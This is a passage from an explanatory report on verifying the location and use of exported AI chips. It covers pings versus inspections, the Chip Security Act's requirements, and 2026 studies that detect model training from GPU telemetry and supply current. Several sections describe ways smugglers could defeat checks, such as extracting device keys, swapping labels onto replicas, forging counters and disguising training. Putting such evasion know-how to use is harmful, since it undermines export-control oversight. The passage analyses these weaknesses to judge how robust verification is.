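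Pings locate chips less precisely than visits do. CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Singapore from China, but not to distinguish between two data centres in the same city. An inspector can confirm which room a chip is in, but only for the day of the visit.

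The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating how much pings and physical inspections would cost in each and how many diverted chips they would find. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. Feldgoise still said pings had serious limitations, and recommended inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads.

### What the cost result depends on

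A model with seven uncertain inputs and ten possible values for each has 10 million combinations, so 10 million scenarios are weaker evidence than they sound. Trying so many shows that the result doesn't depend on one lucky guess about the inputs, but the model could still leave out something that matters.

The main reason to expect pings to find diverted chips more cheaply than inspections is that most of their cost is fixed. A landmark network costs about the same whether it checks 10,000 chips or 500,000, while every extra inspection needs another trip. Avellar and Grunewald's highest estimates for pings are $1 million for firmware and $12.5 million for a year of landmarks. Suppose that 1% of chips have been diverted, that pings identify 80% of those, and that an inspection costs $20,000 and covers 59 chips chosen at random, so that it finds 0.59 diverted chips on average. The 1%, 80%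 and $20,000 are invented for illustration.

| Exported chips | Diverted chips that pings find | Cost of each with pings | Cost of each with random inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80 | $169,000 | $34,000 |
| 50,000 | 400 | $34,000 | $34,000 |
| 500,000 | 4,000 | $3,400 | $34,000 |

On these figures, inspections are cheaper below about 50,000 chips and pings are cheaper above that. BIS has approved far more chips than that for China alone, so a worldwide system would be well above the break-even point. A different cost per visit would move that point, but visits would have to cost much less for inspections to be cheaper at half a million chips.

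Inspections look much more cost-effective when inspectors have a tip about where to go. Suppose a warehouse is meant to hold 1,000 servers containing 8,000 chips, and someone has replaced all the servers with replicas. Even if a full check cost $200,000, exposing the diversion would cost only $25 per chip. CSET's result is easier to believe for routine inspections than for visits guided by good intelligence, and BIS would want to use its few inspectors for guided visits.

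The comparison also depends on what counts as finding a diverted chip. A slow or missing reply to a ping is only a reason for suspicion. In the earlier example with 10,000 chips, 880 were silent and 400 of those were diverted. If investigating each silent chip cost $5,000, the follow-up would cost $4.4 million, or $11,000 per diverted chip, on top of the cost of the network. Investigating whole servers or sites at once would be cheaper. A fair comparison has to include this work, much of which would be inspections.

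Both methods can also be defeated, and the cost comparison changes if smugglers find one easier to defeat than the other. A smuggler who extracts a chip's device key can answer pings from the declared location. If inspectors only read labels, a smuggler can fool them by using a hair dryer to move the label onto a replica, which is much cheaper than attacking a chip's secure hardware. If inspectors also switched the server on and asked it to sign a challenge, the smuggler would have to extract the device key too.

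Pings can also run every day, while a data centre might go a year between inspections. Smugglers supplying DeepSeek reportedly waited until inspectors had left before dismantling the servers, and a daily ping could have revealed the loss the next day. Pings would have been less effective for the Super Micro servers, because the owner could have said they were not responding because they were in storage. A rule that chips must be installed and responding within 30 days of delivery would remove that excuse. Under such a rule, the last of the servers that allegedly left for China by mid-May 2025 would have been overdue by mid-June, two months before Super Micro's audit.

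Counting the diverted chips found per dollar leaves out deterrence. A buyer who knows that BIS might ask for a chip or visit may decide not to resell it, so there will be no diversion to find. Feldgoise told Tavenner that verification could deter some smuggling by making it more expensive, but that nobody can know exactly how much.

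## What the Chip Security Act would require

A chip's owner can usually refuse a ping or an inspection. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would change this for newly exported AI chips by making the Commerce Department require some kind of location check. It would not require any check on what the chips compute.

### Where the bill stands

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in the House on 15 May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, a copy of the House record. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, argued that a country exporting advanced chips needs to be confident that the chips will not reach the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026)).

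Supporters then sought to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The House passed its version of that bill on 22 July, and negotiators released a joint text on 8 December (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). The joint text includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts to* (2026), citing Bloomberg, lists the Chip Security Act as one of three chip measures in the text. Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, had first backed the chip measures on 3 December, the day Huang testified to his committee (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

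On 9 December the Act was still not law. The House Rules Committee was due to consider the defence bill that day, and both chambers would then hold final votes, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

Huizenga set out the full requirements on 28 June in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Negotiators may have changed the wording since then, so the June text is a good guide to the Act but may not be the version Congress votes on.

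### The duty on Commerce

Under the June text, Commerce would have one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred to a new user abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible to reliably verify whether the chip had been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern", which means China, any other country under a US arms embargo, or any country Commerce adds.

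The Act would cover products in the export-control categories for advanced AI chips and the computers containing them, but only those designed or marketed for data centres. That includes the H100, H200 and B200, but not gaming cards, ordinary central processors or network switches. The Act would exempt chips inside the United States and manufacturers, such as TSMC, that make chips to other companies' designs.

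The "mechanism" doesn't have to be inside the chip. The June text permits four kinds:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the licence allows the chips to be
- periodic written confirmation, from an American company or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
- ping-based location verification using a trusted landmark server
- any other mechanism, or combination of them, that Commerce finds can show "with significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip

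Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, it could require pings from a new cloud company in Malaysia but accept written confirmation from an established American one in Germany.

Two qualifications could weaken the duty considerably. Commerce only has to require techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law, and only to the extent consistent with the recommendations it sends to Congress. If Commerce recommended very little, it could argue that the Act didn't oblige it to require more.

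Commerce could also waive the requirements after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. It would have to find that the requirements unduly burden American competitiveness and are inconsistent with national security, and that its existing powers have not adequately addressed competition from foreign chips.

### Kill switches

Under the June text, nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a kill switch (which would let someone disable a chip remotely), geofencing (which would stop a chip working outside a permitted area), or any other mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality. The Act also does not direct Commerce to require a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware.

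The clause limits what the Act orders Commerce to do, but it does not ban kill switches. Another clause preserves the department's enforcement powers under other laws, and Commerce would need authority from one of those laws to require a kill switch.

### Deadlines and reporting

If the president signed the June wording into law on 31 December 2026, Commerce would have to start assessing possible mechanisms that day. Its recommendations to Congress would be due after 210 days, in late July 2027, and its published proposed rules after 270 days, in late September. The final rule and the requirement would be due by the end of 2027.

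Commerce would then have until the end of 2028 to complete a first review of stronger mechanisms. It could take two more years to require any of them, so they might not be compulsory until the end of 2030.

The Act would let Commerce decide whether the final rule requires companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been illegally diverted. Companies would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. The duty would also cover evidence of tampering. These reports would prompt someone to find out why a chip had not replied.

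### How the text has changed

The original bill had shorter deadlines and gave Commerce less discretion. Its text is in AGORA's archive of AI laws and proposals, under *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025). *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main passages of the March 2026 committee version.

| | May 2025, as introduced | March 2026, committee version | June 2026 amendment |
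|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | 1 year | 1 year |
| What Commerce must require | Location verification on every covered chip | A way to verify whether a chip has been illegally diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable" | The same, to the extent consistent with Commerce's recommendations |
| Reporting to BIS | Compulsory | Compulsory | Commerce decides |
| Review of stronger mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 2 years |
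| If Commerce finds them appropriate | It must require them | It may require them | It may require them |

The events that companies would have to report have also changed. The May 2025 version would have required licence holders to report credible information that a chip was somewhere other than its licensed location, had gone to a different user, or had been tampered with. The March version focused on diversion to a destination of concern. If a B200 moved from its licensed site in Singapore to an unapproved company in Malaysia, the licence holder would have had to report it under the first version, but might not under the second.

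In another way, the March version was stricter. The original bill let a licence holder wait to report until it received credible information, but the March version required a report whenever the mechanism failed to clear a chip. A licence holder could therefore have to report a chip just because it did not respond.

### One shipment under each mechanism

Suppose an American server builder sells 125 servers containing 1,000 B200 chips to a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. The seller obtains an export licence and records every serial number before shipping. Its next steps depend on which mechanism the Commerce Department requires.

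Under the audit option, the seller would include a right of inspection in the contract and arrange for an auditor to visit Johor periodically. The auditor would compare the chips there with the list of serial numbers. A successful visit would show that the chips the auditor checked were present that day, but not that they stayed afterwards. The June text does not specify how often the auditor must visit or whether the auditor must switch the chips on. It also permits "inventories" without specifying who must count the chips, so Commerce would have to rule out a count by the buyer's own staff.

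Written confirmation would suit a site that an American company runs. The company would have to certify that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal, and Commerce would have to accept that certification. The company would then periodically confirm that all 1,000 chips were accounted for. The bill calls these company statements "attestations", but they are not signed replies from a chip. They would prove little if the company lied or an employee had falsified its records.

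To use pings, the seller would need Nvidia to supply software or firmware that let each chip sign a challenge. The Johor operator would install it and keep the chips online, and a landmark in Singapore would time the replies. A fast reply would show that the chip wasn't in China, provided nobody had extracted the device key, but not which building in Johor or Singapore held it. A slow reply would leave the chip's location uncertain.

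The fourth option would need Commerce's approval first. The seller might propose that every chip send Nvidia a signed identity report each day, and that the operator in Johor deliver a few randomly chosen chips to the American embassy in Kuala Lumpur at short notice. The signatures would show that the device keys were still in use, and the deliveries would test whether particular chips were nearby. But a chip in China could send its daily report through a relay in Johor, so most of the evidence about location would come from the random deliveries.

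All four checks could succeed even if a Chinese company rented the chips in Johor and trained a model on them. The original bill required Commerce to study "workload verification methods", meaning ways to check what kind of computation a chip is doing, but the June text omits them. It would still let Commerce keep a record of each chip's current end-user, but a record that names a cloud company would not identify that company's customers.

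### Chips already abroad

The new requirement would mostly not apply to chips that are already abroad. It applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, and export law defines an in-country transfer as a change of end use or end-user. An owner in Singapore that bought B200s in 2026 and kept using them for the same purpose would not have to add a mechanism. If the owner sold them to another Singaporean company after the rule took effect, the requirement would apply to that sale.

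Commerce could take until the end of 2027, so about another year of exports could fall outside the requirement. A software check could in principle work on some older chips, and the Act would not stop Nvidia from offering one, but the chips' owners would not have to install it.

Commerce would have broader powers to investigate older chips. The June text allows it to verify the ownership and location of any covered chip that "has been exported", and to keep a record of where each one is and who is using it. But the provision that lets Commerce demand information for that record refers to chips "being exported", so it is less clear whether Commerce could demand information about old sales. These powers would not give American inspectors access to Chinese data centres.

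### Whether the checks are feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that the reaction of Nvidia's own representatives in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm Foster's account.

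Foster wants the bill to pass and the association wants to stop it, so the technical evidence is a better guide than either. "Untested" is partly fair, because the most detailed public trials timed replies from servers rather than signatures from the accelerators inside them, and nobody has shown how well pings work across hundreds of thousands of chips. But "infeasible" is hard to defend for the Act as a whole, because inspections need no new technology, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already estimates locations and covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

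The objection is stronger for the H200, because Nvidia's service does not yet offer signed attestation on Hopper chips. But the June text would not make Commerce require pings from a chip that could not support them, and Commerce could require audits instead. Tying the first requirement to techniques feasible on the day of enactment could, however, force Commerce to leave a method that became practical six months later to the slower review of stronger mechanisms.

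### New security weaknesses

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could exploit the tracking mechanism. Because Nvidia sells the same chips to American companies and government agencies, a flaw in the mechanism might reveal the location of chips in sensitive systems or let an attacker disable them.

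The second danger applies mainly to the original bill, which directed Commerce to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The June text drops that instruction and adds the kill-switch clause. It also directs Commerce to prioritize reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when it develops stronger mechanisms. A ping does not require remote control of a chip, since the chip only has to sign a random number.

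Some risk remains, because any new firmware can contain mistakes. The Act's cybersecurity protection has also become slightly weaker. A July 2025 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) provided that nothing in the Act directed Commerce to require mechanisms that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. By June 2026 the wording was "meaningfully undermine". If Commerce compiled a record of where every exported chip was and who was using it, spies would want to steal it. Audits would avoid the firmware risk but would still add to that record.

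### Lost sales

Opponents also fear that tighter controls will lose American companies business. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, wants a defence bill without measures that would harm the AI chip industry. Foreign buyers might well prefer a supplier that does not report on its customers, particularly if that supplier's chips are nearly as good as American ones.

A landmark network would cost little compared with Nvidia's sales. Losing customers could cost far more, but nobody can measure that loss before the Commerce Department chooses the mechanisms. Buyers of American chips already face licences and questions about resale, so the loss should include only the additional buyers the new checks would drive away.

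Verification could also increase some sales. The original bill's sponsors argued that better protection against smuggling would allow looser export controls and larger shipments to partner countries. The July 2025 draft suggested faster licensing for products with stronger mechanisms. Under the June text, Commerce would report any recommendations for relaxing controls on chips with security mechanisms, but it would not have to relax those controls.

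People can also blame the Act for the effects of accompanying measures. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official under President Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the legislation would ban Blackwell exports to China for 18 months. Such a ban would affect Nvidia's sales more directly than a location check, although Commerce already applies a presumption of denial to those exports.

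### Periodic audits and slow deadlines

Rehman argues instead that the bill is too weak. "Periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so an owner could have time to prepare replicas like those in the alleged Super Micro scheme. However, the wording does not forbid surprise visits, and Commerce could require them in its rule without Congress changing the text.

Rehman also argues that the deadlines are far too long and suspects that industry pressure extended them. The first requirement is now due about six months later than in the original bill. One estimate is that smugglers moved 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025, an average of about 110,000 every six months. The checks would not have stopped all of that smuggling, but the average gives a rough idea of how many more chips could be smuggled because of a delay.

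Commerce needs time to consult companies and write rules it can enforce, and a rushed requirement might leave it with weak software on hundreds of thousands of chips. These are better reasons to delay pings than to delay audits, and Commerce does not have to use the full year. It could start with random inspections and add pings once Nvidia and the landmark operators are ready.

### China's response

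In July 2026, Beijing denounced the plan to put the three chip measures in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It was objecting to the whole package. A year earlier, China's cybersecurity regulator had raised a more specific concern about tracking when it questioned Nvidia about back doors.

China's cooperation would matter most for chips it imports lawfully. The June text applies to exports to any foreign country, so an H200 licensed for a company in Shenzhen would also need a mechanism. An auditor would need access to the Shenzhen site, and a ping would work only if the Chinese owner installed American software. If Beijing forbade both, Commerce would have to find another mechanism it trusted, justify a waiver to Congress, or stop licensing the exports.

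## Recognising training from signals at the chip

An auditor or a landmark server can establish that a chip is in Johor without showing what it is computing. To find out whether it is training a model, a verifier can read the chip's telemetry or clamp a probe around its power cable. Both methods work because training takes the hardware through steps that inference doesn't need. In two experiments published in 2026, software classified these signals correctly 97% to 98% of the time. But the experiments tested few chips at once, and disguised training was harder to detect. If few of the chips being checked are training models, even a 3% error rate would make most alarms false.

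### What the hardware does in each step

*The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide from the AI company Hugging Face, divides training on one chip into three steps. The forward pass runs data through the model and is the only step that inference needs. The backward pass calculates a gradient for each parameter, which indicates how changing that parameter would affect the error. The optimizer then uses the gradients to update the parameters.

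The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, because in a typical layer it needs two large matrix multiplications instead of one. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) recorded the power draw of Nvidia GPUs every 100 milliseconds in 1,788 runs of fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on new data using the same steps. The forward pass produced a short burst of high power, followed by a longer and more variable stretch in the backward pass. Power fell to a plateau when the software paused to save a copy of the model.

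When many chips train a model together, each typically processes different data, so they have to combine their gradients before they update the model. During this exchange, traffic on the links between the chips rises, and their power draw falls while they wait for one another. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing these swings, a large cluster's power draw may fall by 80% to 95% in a fraction of a second, every few seconds. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (2025) reports the same pattern in eight servers training a model of 70 billion parameters. Their power draw looked like a square wave, with regular drops on all of them at once. The pattern can also appear in a whole site's power draw, the subject of *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026).

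Inference has two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In decode, it writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and must reread the model's parameters from memory for each token.

| Step | What the chip does | Main effect on the readings |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | Runs data through the model and stores intermediate results | High power; memory fills |
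| Backward pass | Calculates gradients, with about twice the arithmetic | High but more variable power, for longer |
| Gradient exchange | Sends gradients to other chips and waits for theirs | More link traffic; power drops |
| Parameter update | Reads and rewrites the parameters and the optimizer's running averages | Heavy memory traffic; a brief dip in power |
| Prefill (inference) | Processes the whole prompt | A short burst of high power |
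| Decode (inference) | Writes one token at a time | Lower power for longer; steady memory traffic |

### Why one reading is not enough

Nvidia's *nvmlUtilization_t* defines GPU utilisation as the percentage of time in which at least one program was running on the GPU. The reading can therefore be 100% whether the chip is training a model, serving users or running a program that uses little of its computing capacity.

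Memory use is a better clue. By Hugging Face's figures, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 112 gigabytes in training, before counting intermediate results, while its parameters take up only about 14 gigabytes in inference. But an inference server also stores working data for every conversation in progress, which can fill much of the remaining memory. The parameters of a model eight times as large would also take up about 112 gigabytes in inference.

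Energy use has a similar weakness. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference because it adds a backward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) calls this a fundamental constraint, because a developer cannot remove the extra work and still train the model. But a verifier who sees only energy use does not know how many tokens the chip processed, and inference on three million tokens takes about as much arithmetic as training on one million.

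Rahman and Tajdari also tested whether a chip's ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic could reveal training. Of the 286 non-training configurations they tried, mostly ordinary inference, 101 (35%) had ratios within the range typical of training. A regular cycle in power use isn't proof of training either, because Wang and colleagues found that inference also produces one when a server handles requests in batches that start and finish together.

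A verifier therefore has to combine several readings and look at how they change over time.

### Classifying telemetry

Rahman and Tajdari did this with nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, taken once a second: processor and memory utilisation, the amount of memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the traffic in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the server. Collecting them doesn't noticeably slow the chip or expose the customer's data or model.

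The researchers ran 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 non-AI workloads, such as rendering, scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. (A table in the paper lists only 16 non-AI workloads.) Many workloads ran several times or on several kinds of GPU, which produced 1,404 records from about 117 GPU-hours. The nine kinds of GPU included the H100, H200 and B200. Of the training workloads, 59 were designed to look like something else.

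The researchers divided each record into 30-second windows, starting every 15 seconds, and calculated 166 features for each window. Most were simple statistics, such as the average, maximum and spread, with 13 for each of the nine readings. Another 15 compared utilisation, power and memory with their own values between 1 and 20 seconds earlier, to show whether a pattern repeats. The rest included ratios between readings and measures of how memory filled up at the start of a job.

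A random forest then classified each window. A random forest is a collection of decision trees that each apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, then vote on the answer. This one used 400 trees in two stages. The first stage separates AI work from other work, and the second separates training from inference. The second stage ignores absolute levels of power and memory so that it learns the patterns typical of training rather than the wattage of a particular GPU.

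The records were divided into five groups. The classifier was trained on four and tested on the fifth, and this was repeated until each group had served as the test. All windows from one run stayed in the same group, because neighbouring windows share half their readings and the classifier could otherwise have scored well by recognising a run it had already seen.

The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It detected 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.1% of other windows as training. With five-second windows, accuracy was almost the same, at 98.15%. In a harder test that left out a whole workload at a time, accuracy on undisguised work was 97.6%.

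The classifier also worked well on unfamiliar hardware. When the researchers trained it on data from eight kinds of GPU and tested it on undisguised work on the ninth, it was right at least 99.4% of the time. Training on data from only one kind was much less reliable, and classifiers trained only on a consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre chips. A government would therefore need examples from many kinds of GPU, but perhaps not from every model it wanted to monitor.

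### Results on disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise in five rounds, improving the classifier after each round. Once the classifier had seen examples from a family, it detected 100% of the disguises in that family. They also left out one family at a time to measure something more important, how well the classifier detects a disguise it has never seen.

| Disguised training the classifier had not seen | Average accuracy |
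|---|---|
| All families except the two from the final round | 95.2% |
| All 20 families | 92.2% |
| Families that used several GPUs | 99.6% to 100% |
| The two families from the final round | 43% and 87% |

The designers of the final round knew how the classifier worked. Those results are a reason for a government not to publish the exact classifier it uses, but relying on secrecy for long would be unwise.

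The multi-GPU results are the most encouraging, because training a large model takes many chips. Rahman and Tajdari attribute them partly to traffic between GPUs, and say the classifier learned to recognise exchanges over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips. None of the nine readings measures NVLink traffic, though, so the classifier presumably detected it indirectly, through changes in power and utilisation. The experiments used at most eight GPUs in one server, whereas a frontier training run uses thousands across many servers.

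### When telemetry can be trusted

Telemetry is accurate when nobody interferes with it. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to a smart plug and compared the power drawn at the wall with the power the GPU reported. When the workload was not disguised, each extra watt the GPU reported corresponded to about 0.97 extra watts at the wall.

Whether someone interferes with the telemetry depends on who controls the server. Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia rents B200s to a customer and wants to know whether the customer is training a model. The company controls the server, so it can collect the telemetry without relying on the customer. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already gathers most of these readings. A regulator would still have to trust the cloud company.

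A suspect who owns the servers is a harder case. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters. Rahman and Tajdari assume that this cannot happen, and list what would have to be true:

- The monitoring program can read the counters by a route the owner cannot alter.
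- The chip signs the readings with a key in its hardware, together with a fresh nonce, so that the owner cannot substitute or replay them.
- The verifier can confirm that nobody has replaced the monitoring program or its classifier.

Nvidia's attestation provides part of this machinery, but it does not cover readings such as power draw. The 98.2% result therefore applies to genuine readings, and a government could not assume that a hostile operator would supply them.

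### Measuring current at the power cable

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a Rogowski probe, a coil that senses changes in electric current, around the cable that supplies most of a GPU's power. The current is a physical side channel because it changes with the computation, so the method does not rely on reports from the chip or its software.

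The experiment used a single H200, 17 openly available language models (4 billion to 21 billion parameters) and 25 non-AI workloads. For each model, the chip ran inference and three ordinary kinds of fine-tuning, ten times each. It also ran each non-AI workload ten times. This gave 930 five-second traces, with about 10 million measurements per second.

They calculated 30 features from each trace, and none depended on the signal's overall strength. Twenty-two described the signal's frequencies, meaning how much of its variation was fast and how much was slow. The other eight described its shape over time, such as how often the chip switched between busy and quiet periods. A two-stage random forest again classified the work, first as AI or not and then as training or not.

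They divided the data by model, so the classifier always faced language models it had not seen in training. It was right 97% of the time, with a "macro F1" of 0.955. F1 combines two measures. For training, precision is the share of traces labelled "training" that really are training, and recall is the share of real training traces that get the label. Then:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

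F1 is 1 for a perfect classifier and falls sharply if either precision or recall is low. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for training, inference and non-AI work, so each class counts equally regardless of how many traces it has.

Macro F1 matters here because 510 of the 930 traces came from training. A classifier that labelled every trace "training" would be right 55% of the time, but its F1 would be 0.71 for training and zero for the other two classes, giving a macro F1 of 0.24. The real classifier scored 0.955, so it did well on all three classes.

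Such fast measurements were unnecessary. Nearly all the useful variation was below 20,000 cycles per second, and accuracy was still about 95% when the researchers reduced the sampling rate 256-fold. Cheaper recording equipment might therefore be good enough.

### Why the parameter update stands out

The clearest sign of training in these traces was the optimizer's update. The forward and backward passes consist mostly of large multiplications, which keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. In the update, the chip fetches each parameter with its gradient and running averages, does a little arithmetic and writes the results back. The arithmetic units spend most of this time waiting for memory, so the chip draws less current.

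Updating a model's parameters takes a chip much longer to move the data than to do the arithmetic. With the usual training method, a model of 4 billion parameters has about 64 gigabytes of parameters, gradients and running averages. An H200 can move 4,800 gigabytes per second, so reading them takes at least 13 milliseconds, and writing the new values takes nearly as long. The arithmetic, perhaps a dozen operations per parameter, would take well under a millisecond at the chip's top speed. The forward and backward passes on a batch of 4,000 tokens, however, would keep the arithmetic units busy for about a quarter of a second.

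The update therefore appears as a short, quiet dip with mostly slow variation. Inference has no update step. A fast probe is useful partly because the dip lasts only a few hundredths of a second, so telemetry taken once a second would usually miss it or blur it into the signal around it.

Gargiulo and Kulp then recorded 680 traces of training under four disguises. When tested on a disguise it had not been trained on, the classifier detected at least 99% of the traces for three of the disguises and 48% to 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that checks for the update's dip raised the last figure to at least 98%. The researchers had set the rule's threshold using the undisguised recordings, so it caused no extra false alarms on those, but it did cause some on recordings they had held back.

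### Why a probe is harder to falsify

An operator can change a telemetry reading by changing a number in software. A probe belongs to the verifier and measures the current directly, so to disguise training from it, the operator has to change what the chip does. In Gargiulo and Kulp's examples, the disguises made training 28% to 69% slower than ordinary fine-tuning, so a six-week run could take between eight and nineteen weeks.

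Someone could still move or damage the probe, or interfere with its recordings, so it would need a tamper-evident housing and a secure connection to the verifier. The verifier would also need an identity check to know which chip was at the other end of the cable.

Gargiulo and Kulp say that an observer can read the signal without the operator's cooperation, but this is true only after somebody has opened the server and attached the probe. They acknowledge that the method would probably need continuous monitoring on site.

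### Checking work against a declaration

Both experiments used classifiers that learned from examples of training. The newest study of a chip's current draw, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), published on 24 November 2026, used a detector that needed no such examples. Kimpson recorded the current of an H200 doing the work its operator had declared, and the detector raised an alarm whenever the current looked different. The detector was an isolation forest, which gives a recording a high score if random yes-or-no questions quickly separate it from the others.

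Kimpson's detector flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows of training, including disguised training. Running continuously for a day of tests, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes it was scored on, with a median delay of 3 seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, which consisted of prefill, decode and idling.

The false-alarm result is weaker than it looks because the chip was idle for nearly all of those 8.8 hours and spent only about 28 minutes on declared inference. There were no false alarms during inference, but with so little data the true rate could be as high as six an hour.

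An alarm also means only that the work was undeclared. When the chip ran undeclared non-AI programs, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to an investigation but doesn't show that anyone has broken the rules.

The method depends heavily on the first recordings. In one test, Kimpson left idling out of the examples the detector learned from, but used it to set the alarm threshold. The detector then missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working perfectly. A verifier can catch such failures by running known training on the chip, preferably training that is hard to tell from the declared work, and checking that the alarm sounds. Recordings also have to span several days, because a detector using a short reference from one day wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of inference on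 other days.

Kimpson also tested Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers. The version trained to resist disguises labelled 100% of ordinary prefill as training. The other version wrongly flagged only 2.4% of it, but completely missed one of the disguised runs. Kimpson used a much smaller model, with 168 million parameters, and different recording settings, so these results don't refute the original ones, but they show that a classifier with 97% accuracy in one laboratory can fail in another, even on the same type of chip.

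### Larger runs and reinforcement learning

Gargiulo and Kulp made sure that every training trace contained at least one complete parameter update. In a large run, updates can be much further apart. Hugging Face reports that DeepSeek trained on about 14 trillion tokens with roughly 60 million tokens per update, or about 230,000 updates. These figures match DeepSeek-V3, whose training would have taken two thousand H800s about 58 days, or one update every 21 or 22 seconds. A five-second recording started at random would have less than a one-in-four chance of including an update. A one-minute recording would be long enough to include one, but nobody has tested whether the dip is equally clear when thousands of chips share the work.

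Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model's reasoning, is a harder case. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the optimizer changes the parameters to make good attempts more likely. Writing the attempts is inference, and it can be most of the work. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports that writing attempts takes between 49% and more than 90% of each training step when the stages run one after another, and that developers use the same software for it as for serving customers.

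Such a run would therefore look like inference much of the time. The parameter updates still have to happen somewhere, but a probe would not detect them if its chip only generated attempts. Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp list reinforcement learning among their ordinary training workloads, so their accuracy figures may not apply to it. This gap is serious because reinforcement learning is now an important part of how developers train reasoning models.

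### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a cloud company runs 1,010 jobs, of which 10 are training. Its classifier misses 3% of training jobs and wrongly flags 3% of the others, which is close to the results for telemetry. On average, it will detect 9.7 of the 10 training jobs and wrongly flag 30 of the other 1,000. Only 9.7 of the 39.7 flagged jobs, or about 24%, will be training.

If T jobs are training and N are not, and the classifier detects a share r of the first group and wrongly flags a share f of the second, then:

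share of alarms that are real = rT / (rT + fN)

The same classifier can be nearly useless or very convincing, depending on how common training is:

| Training jobs | Other jobs | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.97 | 30 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 9.7 | 30 | 24% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 97 | 30 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 970 | 30 | 97% |

Disguises make this worse. If the 10 training jobs used a disguise that the classifier detected only 43% of the time, 4.3 of the 34.3 alarms, or 13%, would be real. In the original example, the company would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 3% to about 0.1% for 90% of alarms to be real.

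A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the errors were independent, retesting the 39.7 flagged jobs would leave 9.4 real alarms and 0.9 false ones, so 91% would be real. But a legitimate job that looks like training will probably still look like it an hour later. Repeating the test would not have cleared the prefill that one classifier always mislabelled, for example. A better second check would use a different source, such as the customer's records or a probe.

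If other evidence has already led investigators to put the chance that a job is training at 50%, an alarm from this classifier raises it to 97%.

### What access each method needs

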